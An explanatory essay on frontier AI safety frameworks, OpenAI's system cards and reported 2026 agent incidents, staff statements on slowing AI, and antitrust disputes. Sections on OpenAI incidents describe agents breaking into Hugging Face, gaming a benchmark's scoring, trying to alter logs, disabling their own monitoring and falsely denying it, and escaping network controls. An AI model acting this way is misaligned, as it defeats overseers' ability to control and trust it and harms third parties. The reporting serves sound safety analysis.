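Some critics think the companies that publish the most also avoid the hardest questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with today's methods to end in disaster. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by MIRI writers Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025.

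Their main objection is that the companies list the dangers they can foresee and guard against those, but never estimate the total risk. Google DeepMind set its thresholds by analysing "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Meta considered a catastrophe only if its staff could trace how a model would cause it and simulate the scenario. If a framework covered ten paths and left a 0.1% chance of disaster on each, the risk from those paths would be about 1%. A further 5% chance of disaster by a path nobody had thought of would bring the total to about 6%, most of it outside the framework.

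Collman and colleagues also accuse the labs of treating a test result as a fact about the model. They insert the missing words into the companies' sentences, for example adding "we assess to" before "pose" where Google DeepMind wrote of models that "pose risks of severe harm". A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have held back. They found the frameworks made little or no allowance for dangers that tests miss.

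They also object to vague promises. Google DeepMind wrote that if its safeguards seemed inadequate, its response "may involve" putting a model on hold, which leaves the company free to carry on. They want each lab to publish its estimates of the total risk and of how reliable its safeguards are, and to say how much remaining risk it would accept. They suspect labs avoid this because honest numbers would frighten investors and governments.

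Google addressed part of the criticism in later documents. Collman and colleagues had complained that the early 2025 framework treated automated AI research as a form of misuse, when the main danger is that the labs themselves lose control of what they build. In the Argon report, Google assesses automated AI research under loss of control. The report also has a section on models that recognise tests or deliberately underperform in them, and another on the key assumptions behind Google's judgement of loss-of-control risk.

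Google wrote in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that estimates of harm from weapons are "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". Google still makes them as a rough guide to which scenarios matter most. That is a reasonable use of uncertain estimates, but it covers only known scenarios. Shah and colleagues deal with unknown ones mainly by assuming that progress will be smooth. Collman and colleagues left the April 2025 plan out of their review. They thought it insufficient for many of the same reasons, but welcomed its publication and its clearer assumptions.

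Collman and colleagues want labs to publish a figure for the risk of unforeseen catastrophe so that others can challenge it, though they accept that it would be a guess. A lab could reply that publishing a guess would give it false authority. Collman and colleagues have the better argument, at least for companies that already act on such guesses. Anthropic's judgment that a severe hidden fault is "very unlikely" is already such an estimate, in words instead of a number.

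## OpenAI's launch reports and incident disclosures, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI puts most of its estimates of danger in the system cards it publishes with new models. The early cards dealt with harm a model might do. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was also publishing accounts of what its agents had done, and regulators had begun to ask about them.

### How a test result becomes a published rating

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, set the pattern for its later launch reports. It reported that more than 50 outside experts had tried to draw harmful answers out of the model. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this.

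In December 2023 OpenAI added a procedure for the worst dangers, the first version of its Preparedness Framework. That version rated each model from low to critical in four areas, one of which was persuasion. The 2025 version dropped persuasion and kept only the top two levels. A rating now takes four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests that stand in for a dangerous ability. They choose in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold.
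2. If a model scores that high, specialists look more closely, for instance by bringing in expert red teams or running trials in which people use the model.
3. Staff write up the evidence for the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more tests.
4. If the model has crossed it, staff describe their safeguards and the group advises the leadership on whether they are good enough.

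OpenAI promises not to release a model it rates "High" until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model it rates "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

OpenAI doesn't rate its models on test scores alone. In July 2025, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks online, as "High" for biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

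OpenAI gave a more detailed public account of Astra's cyber rating, including its early doubts. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the "Critical" threshold. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI wrote on 1 September, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold".

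The words "we now believe" present the rating as a judgment, as MIRI's writers had asked the labs to do. OpenAI's added explanation closely follows the framework's definition of "Critical" and gives no success rate. The rate matters because attackers can try again. A model that breaks into a system on one attempt in five will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time.

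When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that the model might or might not be totally safe, and that no frontier developer should be the one to decide.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who oversaw the writing of these reports for 12 launches, resigned in early October 2026. He had also led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, an AFP story in Japan Today. After three and a half years, he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. He left within days of the company dismissing three other safety staff, but TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

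Robinson gave his reasons in The Atlantic. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson agreed that the company had "thrived by trial and error" but wrote that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow in scale as the systems become more capable. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), his example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

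His argument holds even if OpenAI keeps getting better at safety. If each generation of models fails half as often as the last, but a typical failure does three times as much harm, expected harm rises by half with each generation (0.5 × 3 = 1.5) and is about five times as high after four generations. Trial and error works only while people can recover from the errors. Google DeepMind rejects gradual release as a way to handle severe harms on the same grounds in its safety plan.

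Robinson did not blame his former colleagues, whom he called smart and hardworking, but wrote that OpenAI fails to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He thought the recent mistakes were typical of how quickly and flexibly people there work, and that such a place was "no place to grow artificial minds". He also warned that the industry had not even defined alignment, and that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in use. The warning about tests applies to the system cards he used to oversee, because they describe how models behaved during testing.

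He wanted AI labs to work like nuclear power plants or airlines, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He thought one person's mistake should not be enough to cause a disaster. He wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

That is only partly true. Engineers in those industries can teach a lab to plan, check its work and install backups, but they can't tell it what its next model will do. They have usually had far better ways to predict how their own machines will behave. A few days earlier, OpenAI had made a similar point about its planned safety cases, blaming the "emergent complexity" of each new level of capability.

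OpenAI told Bloomberg it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also said it was making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. That last statement came closest to answering Robinson's complaint about speed, although OpenAI itself judges what it can manage.

By 2026 a departing employee could criticise OpenAI without risking vested equity, so Robinson's essay is weaker evidence of sincerity than Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign an exit agreement. But few critics know the company's safety procedures as well as Robinson does, and he had helped to build the system he was criticising.

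### From scenarios to events

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later called this a "warning shot". Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. In June, one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

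On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

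Those two cases reveal a difficulty with Robinson's remedy, which is that redundancy protects people only if the agent can't disable the backup. Suppose that training fails to prevent a harmful action one time in ten, and that monitoring misses one in ten. If the two layers fail independently, one action in a hundred gets through. But if a misbehaving agent also disables its monitor half the time, the monitor fails in 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.1) = 55% of cases, and more than five actions in a hundred get through.

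Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, wrote that a cynic might call the disclosures publicity stunts, and that some people see them as evidence of "slapdash" security and testing rather than of AI slipping out of control. OpenAI's account could be true even if its security was poor. Weak isolation would explain how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company once they could.

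The charge that safety warnings are publicity is less convincing for incident disclosures than for capability ratings. Transformer noted that Sam Altman had made this charge in April about Anthropic's warnings over Claude Mythos Preview. He spoke of "fear-based marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then selling the shelter. Within five months OpenAI had given Astra its highest danger rating, which also showed customers how capable Astra was. An account of agents disobeying OpenAI and lying about it is a much worse advertisement, because businesses want agents that stay within their instructions.

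### OpenAI's account of the break-in, and METR's

OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The company then let outsiders investigate. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and METR published their findings on 26 August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

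| | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the event | "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" | a coordinated "multi-day hack" |
| What the agents wanted | solutions to the benchmark | mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored |
| How they worked | on their own, without instructions to break in | about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack |

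*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) helps explain the difference over motive. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to alter logs. Since they could already cheat, they had little need for stolen answers, but they did need to know what the scoring system would detect.

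METR's version is more worrying. If a model steals answers, its developer can replace the spoiled test. But agents that study how people grade them and interfere with the records undermine the method developers use to decide whether any model is safe, and OpenAI's ratings depend on the same kind of evidence.

METR worked within limits set by OpenAI, which defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. According to a company account that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This was arguably the more serious failure of control, but it fell outside the dates OpenAI had set.

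OpenAI could also redact the report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post about the report on the forum LessWrong, accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an air crash.

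Six days is short for an event that involved 1,200 agents, but the terms did not stop METR from publishing a finding about the agents' motives that differed from OpenAI's and was less comfortable for the company. METR has asked all AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

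### Two pauses and a shelved model

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company said it was tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that it also moved resources towards safety.

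A month later, a research model got past OpenAI's network controls and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Stopping was cautious, but it was necessary because the controls had failed soon after the company promised to strengthen them. The episode followed the cycle of failure and repair that Robinson described.

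During the second pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

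OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a time when its rivals were releasing models every few weeks. The sacrifice was real but short, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. The decision is more credible than most delays because OpenAI's reason, that it could not trust the model to behave, would not appeal to customers. By contrast, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, they said the models were too good at something dangerous.

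Labs publish system cards when they release models. When a lab shelves a model, it therefore loses the usual occasion to publish what was wrong with it, and outsiders may get the least documentation on the most instructive failures.

### The rules of November 2026

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages of a model's life. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. When staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the safeguards must also address misuse by the public. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage.

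OpenAI also said it had introduced safety cases, which had still been an aspiration in September. Its early guidelines for them covered technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The value of a safety case depends on who reviews it and whether they have the authority to reject it.

Another new safeguard is a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In that time, 1,200 agents each acting once every five seconds would take 8,400 more actions. This is a great improvement on the days that the break-in at Hugging Face lasted, but the 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order. OpenAI would gain more by noticing such behaviour sooner than by reducing the 35 seconds further.

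These measures supply some of the redundancy that Robinson wanted. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Outsiders usually can't verify this, since they don't know when the company would otherwise have released its models. The best evidence is GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had a planned release date for it and missed it.

### What disclosure cost

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, two days before the company published the new rules. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

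By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers argue the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover such tests.

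OpenAI would find it awkward to rely fully on that argument. In May, two months before the break-in, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets European and Californian law. It says in the framework that its risk assessments cover models released publicly "and in some cases internally", where the danger comes from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Agents that try to alter logs come close to that description.

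Disclosing the Hugging Face attack probably added little to OpenAI's legal troubles. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping it secret, and California is suing over the attack itself. Disclosing the two monitoring cases of 20 October may have added more trouble, because they took place inside OpenAI and might otherwise never have come to light. Those disclosures are therefore better evidence of candour.

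OpenAI's Medicare breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The delay gave the government a second grievance, on top of the breach itself, and a reason to doubt that OpenAI would report the next breach promptly.

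California's SB 53 would not have closed that gap. It gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent that denied weakening its monitoring might meet that test, but a breach of an Australian data portal that hurt nobody would not, so the company is largely free to decide whether to publish such a case.

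A lab that cared only about money would weigh the cost of reporting an incident against the chance of exposure. Suppose an incident costs $40 million if the lab reports it and $100 million if someone else reveals it. Silence is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below 40%. If lawmakers add a $300 million penalty for concealment, that threshold falls to 10%.

Other labs could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish nothing about their own incidents. The Decoder noted that METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. But the investigations the Commission is reportedly planning concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems.

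American aviation law offers a partial answer. It keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays. Lawmakers could give similar protection to the reports of AI companies that disclose incidents promptly, and punish companies that hide them. California could still use other evidence to prove that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. Shielding companies from liability for the incident itself would go too far, because a careless lab could then escape the consequences by reporting it.

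OpenAI has asked for rules that would also bind its competitors. In September it called for mandatory national safety requirements and backed a California bill on independent safety assessments. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it later said its pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and proposed shared safety checks that labs would have to pass before building more capable systems. Such rules would suit a company that has already paid for many of the safeguards, but they would also reduce the advantage a less careful rival gains by continuing while OpenAI pauses.

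The federal government has not imposed such rules. AFP reported that after a White House meeting that autumn, top AI executives said they had committed to internal controls and outside analysts as an alternative. President Trump opposes regulating AI and calls warnings of its dangers a "hoax".

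## Two joint statements signed by lab staff, 2023 and 2026

In 2023, leaders and staff of AI companies signed a short statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the same companies signed a much longer one, which asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown.

### Twenty-two words on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the first statement on 30 May 2023. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

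David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, initiated the 2023 statement. He later told Canadian legislators that the subject had been taboo for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement's preamble also said that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and that a succinct text might help.

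The Columbia Journalism Review explained that a short text also avoided arguments, because the signatories did not agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would have diluted the message. An open letter that March had demanded a six-month halt to work on models more powerful than GPT-4, and the labs had not complied.

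Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the 2023 statement, but Meta's leaders did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and David Silver, a scientist behind Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on release, including Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Time's article *Dan Hendrycks* later reported more than 500.

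The sentence leaves out how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, who should prevent it and what they should do. A chief executive could therefore sign it and still start training a larger model without contradicting it.

The organisers had a limited aim. They wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction* that they hoped to bring the subject into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people will discuss seriously. One signatory, who gives talks to officials and business leaders, later wrote that they almost always show a slide with the statement's text and some of the signatories' names. This is only one person's experience, but the organisers had this use in mind.

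Critics said the statement drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in the Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. Baker's examples of present harm were exploited workers, stolen data, heavy energy use and algorithms that treat people unfairly. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from such practices.

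Hendrycks replied that it would be reckless to ignore present harms and equally reckless to consider only those. His press release called for action on both present harms and extinction, but the sentence that people signed mentions only extinction. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The accusation of hype is more plausible for the executives than for university scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, who was not selling a chatbot.

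Signing was risky for researchers while the subject was taboo. Each signature reduced the risk for the next person, and once the heads of three labs had signed, their employees had little to fear. The number and variety of signatories are therefore better evidence of real concern than any single signature.

### A request to Washington

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It makes its argument in roughly 160 words. The leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", so society may need a way to gain time. But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all of them together.

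The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

They also did not say what the tools would be. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, wanted governments to start by making labs disclose more about how they train models and use them internally, because officials can't decide how fast AI development should go without seeing how fast it is going. After that, he wanted ways for countries to verify that others were keeping an agreement.

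Stan counted 1,134 signatories on the evening of publication. The statement's own page soon showed 1,171, and the writer Simon Willison reported 1,324 on 2 August (Willison (2026)). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), quotes a breakdown by Andrew Trask, who counted the signatories from three companies on 28 July and compared each count with the company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

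| Company | Some of the senior signatories | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer; Saachi Jain, head of safety | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google | Anca Dragan, vice president for AI safety and alignment; Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |
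| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Dawn Song, vice president for AI research; Summer Yue, director of alignment and risk | not counted | not counted |

The shares are low partly because LinkedIn's totals include sales, legal and finance staff as well as researchers. Mowshowitz noted that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed, and that xAI was conspicuously missing.

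The differences between companies may reflect their managers' views as much as their staff's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported. An OpenAI researcher who signed needed no courage to do so, because the company publicly agreed. Zhao and Song did not have that protection at Meta. Song had also signed the 2023 statement.

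### The two texts compared

| | Center for AI Safety, 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Human extinction, from no stated cause | Automated research speeds up AI progress until people can't understand or control the systems |
| Action requested | Treat the risk as a global priority | Develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development |
| Who should act | Nobody in particular | The US government, in support of an international effort |
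| Cost to the signatory | Some risk to a researcher's reputation; no commitment | Little at OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly more at Google and Meta; lower earnings if governments ever use the tools |

The 2023 statement warned of extinction but did not ask anyone in particular to act. The 2026 statement specifically asked for the power to stop, but it described the danger more mildly, as a loss of control, and did not use the words "extinction" or "pause". Fewer people at the labs would have signed a statement that combined the 2023 warning with the 2026 request.

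Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was far too soft. He compared the opening, which says that a better future "is not guaranteed", to engineers telling the public that a new bridge could greatly improve their commute when some of them expected it to collapse. He also thought "address emerging risks" was ambiguous, because a reader might take it to mean break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, while a signatory might mean machines that replace humanity. Soares would have asked for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but he thought far fewer people would have signed a statement that included "stop", and he defended leaving it out.

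### What the signatories wrote for themselves

Of the 1,171 signatories, 76 added comments in a personal capacity, and some of these comments went much further than the statement. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was racing towards an "intelligence explosion", in which AI's ability to create better AI reaches a critical point, like a runaway nuclear chain reaction. He concluded, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want "an internationally coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban on AI development".

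Other OpenAI signatories were much less certain. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, wrote elsewhere that he did not know whether a deliberate slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Another employee, who posts as viemccoy, supported pacing but opposed stopping, and promised to fight any permanent pause.

Gao and Ball could sign the same text only if it made no claim that Ball rejected. A joint statement can therefore say only what the most hesitant signatories the organisers want will accept, and everyone with stronger views signs something weaker than they believe. Employers also limit what it says, since a company that helps with the wording, as OpenAI did, is unlikely to suggest a sentence that would alarm its investors.

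Most people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are probably at least as worried as it suggests. A few may be less worried, since a junior researcher has reasons unrelated to AI to sign when their chief scientist and head of safety have both done so.

### Why no lab wants to slow down alone

The pressure the signatories describe is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Axios called it a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example in game theory.

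Suppose labs A and B can each slow down or race. If they go at the same speed, each earns 10. If only one races, it takes most of the customers and earns 16, while the other earns 2. Each lab that races also adds five percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each lab would lose 100, which lowers each lab's expected earnings by 5.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets −3, B gets 11 |
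| **A races** | A gets 11, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (11 against 10) or races (0 against −3). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 0, though each could have had 10 if both had slowed.

A binding agreement with a fine of 4 for racing would solve the problem, because each lab would then do better to slow down whatever the other did. But if inspectors caught only half the cheats, the average fine would be 2, and A should slow down only if it expected B to do so too. The signatories want technical tools as well as a treaty because governments can't enforce a limit on training that they can't detect.

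John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. He wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The dilemma also depends on how dangerous the labs think their own work is. If each racing lab added nine percentage points to the chance of disaster instead of five, A would do better to slow down even if B raced. A lab leader who calls the danger grave but says the company can't slow down alone must believe that slowing down would make little difference, usually because rivals would soon build the same thing. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. The argument may be true, but every lab can make it at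 the same time. Labs also sometimes pause despite the pressure to race. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days that autumn after its controls failed.

The example includes only the labs' own losses. A real catastrophe would mostly hurt people who own no part of either company, so a government might have good reason to slow the labs down even if both preferred to race.

A reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that this government would listen. The reader argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in 2023. *Pacing the Frontier* was instead aimed at an administration that does not want international bodies to have a say over important technology. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that public signals from credible people make it politically safer for officials to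 act.

### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

Labs that tried to solve the problem among themselves could break US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. An agreement to release better products more slowly resembles the kind the law was written to prevent.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, which would make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers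 across the country.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. *Pacing the Frontier* makes such a request, so it is much safer legally than four rivals agreeing with one another online. The suit may be weakest on whether public posts supporting an idea amount to an agreement.

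Amodei had anticipated this difficulty, writing that the government should mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but wrote, "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, partly supports Altman in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than one might think from the debate over a waiver. Much depends on what the labs want to do together, since agreeing to delay a model takes something away from customers and sharing safety test results does not.

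Officials reacted to Amodei's request with suspicion. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but he said companies asking for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption set off all his "alarm bells", because the regulations would keep out challengers (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The administration took the same view as Ferguson, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) called the request a ruse. Congress had been more open to the idea before the dispute. Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*) reported that senators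 had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

The payoff example shows why the suspicion is reasonable. Suppose AI posed no danger and slowing down together saved each lab 3 in computing costs. Each lab would get 13 if both slowed and 10 if both raced, so they would still want an agreement, and customers would get worse products. A lab's wish to coordinate is therefore not evidence that it fears a catastrophe. Its willingness to let outsiders attend the talks and publish the terms would be better evidence.

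In November, antitrust experts told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, whether they thought the law should give special protection to rivals who agree to slow down for safety (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from regulators would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another thought the companies' incentives had already proved inadequate and that regulation in advance would be better than relying on them.

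One expert cited a Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, that is an unfavourable precedent for the labs. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the court rejected that defence, because a group of competitors may not decide that competition is too dangerous. A lab that defended a joint slowdown by citing the risk of extinction would be making a similar argument, with far higher stakes.

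The experts preferred guidance in the form of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. Such a letter could make it much easier for labs to start talking, but it would not stop private customers from suing, as private customers did in September. Only Congress could reliably protect the labs from such suits, and most of the experts did not want Congress to try.

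## Jacob Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed with him, September 2026

Lab employees avoided the word "extinction" in *Pacing the Frontier*. Six weeks after they published it, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Several of those people publicly agreed with him.

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

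### Seven posts

Coxon was a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, not a safety specialist. He had spent three years working on the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. This work makes models more capable, so he was helping to build what he feared.

Coxon first wrote that AI systems will soon be superhuman and able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces that post and the next, in which he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

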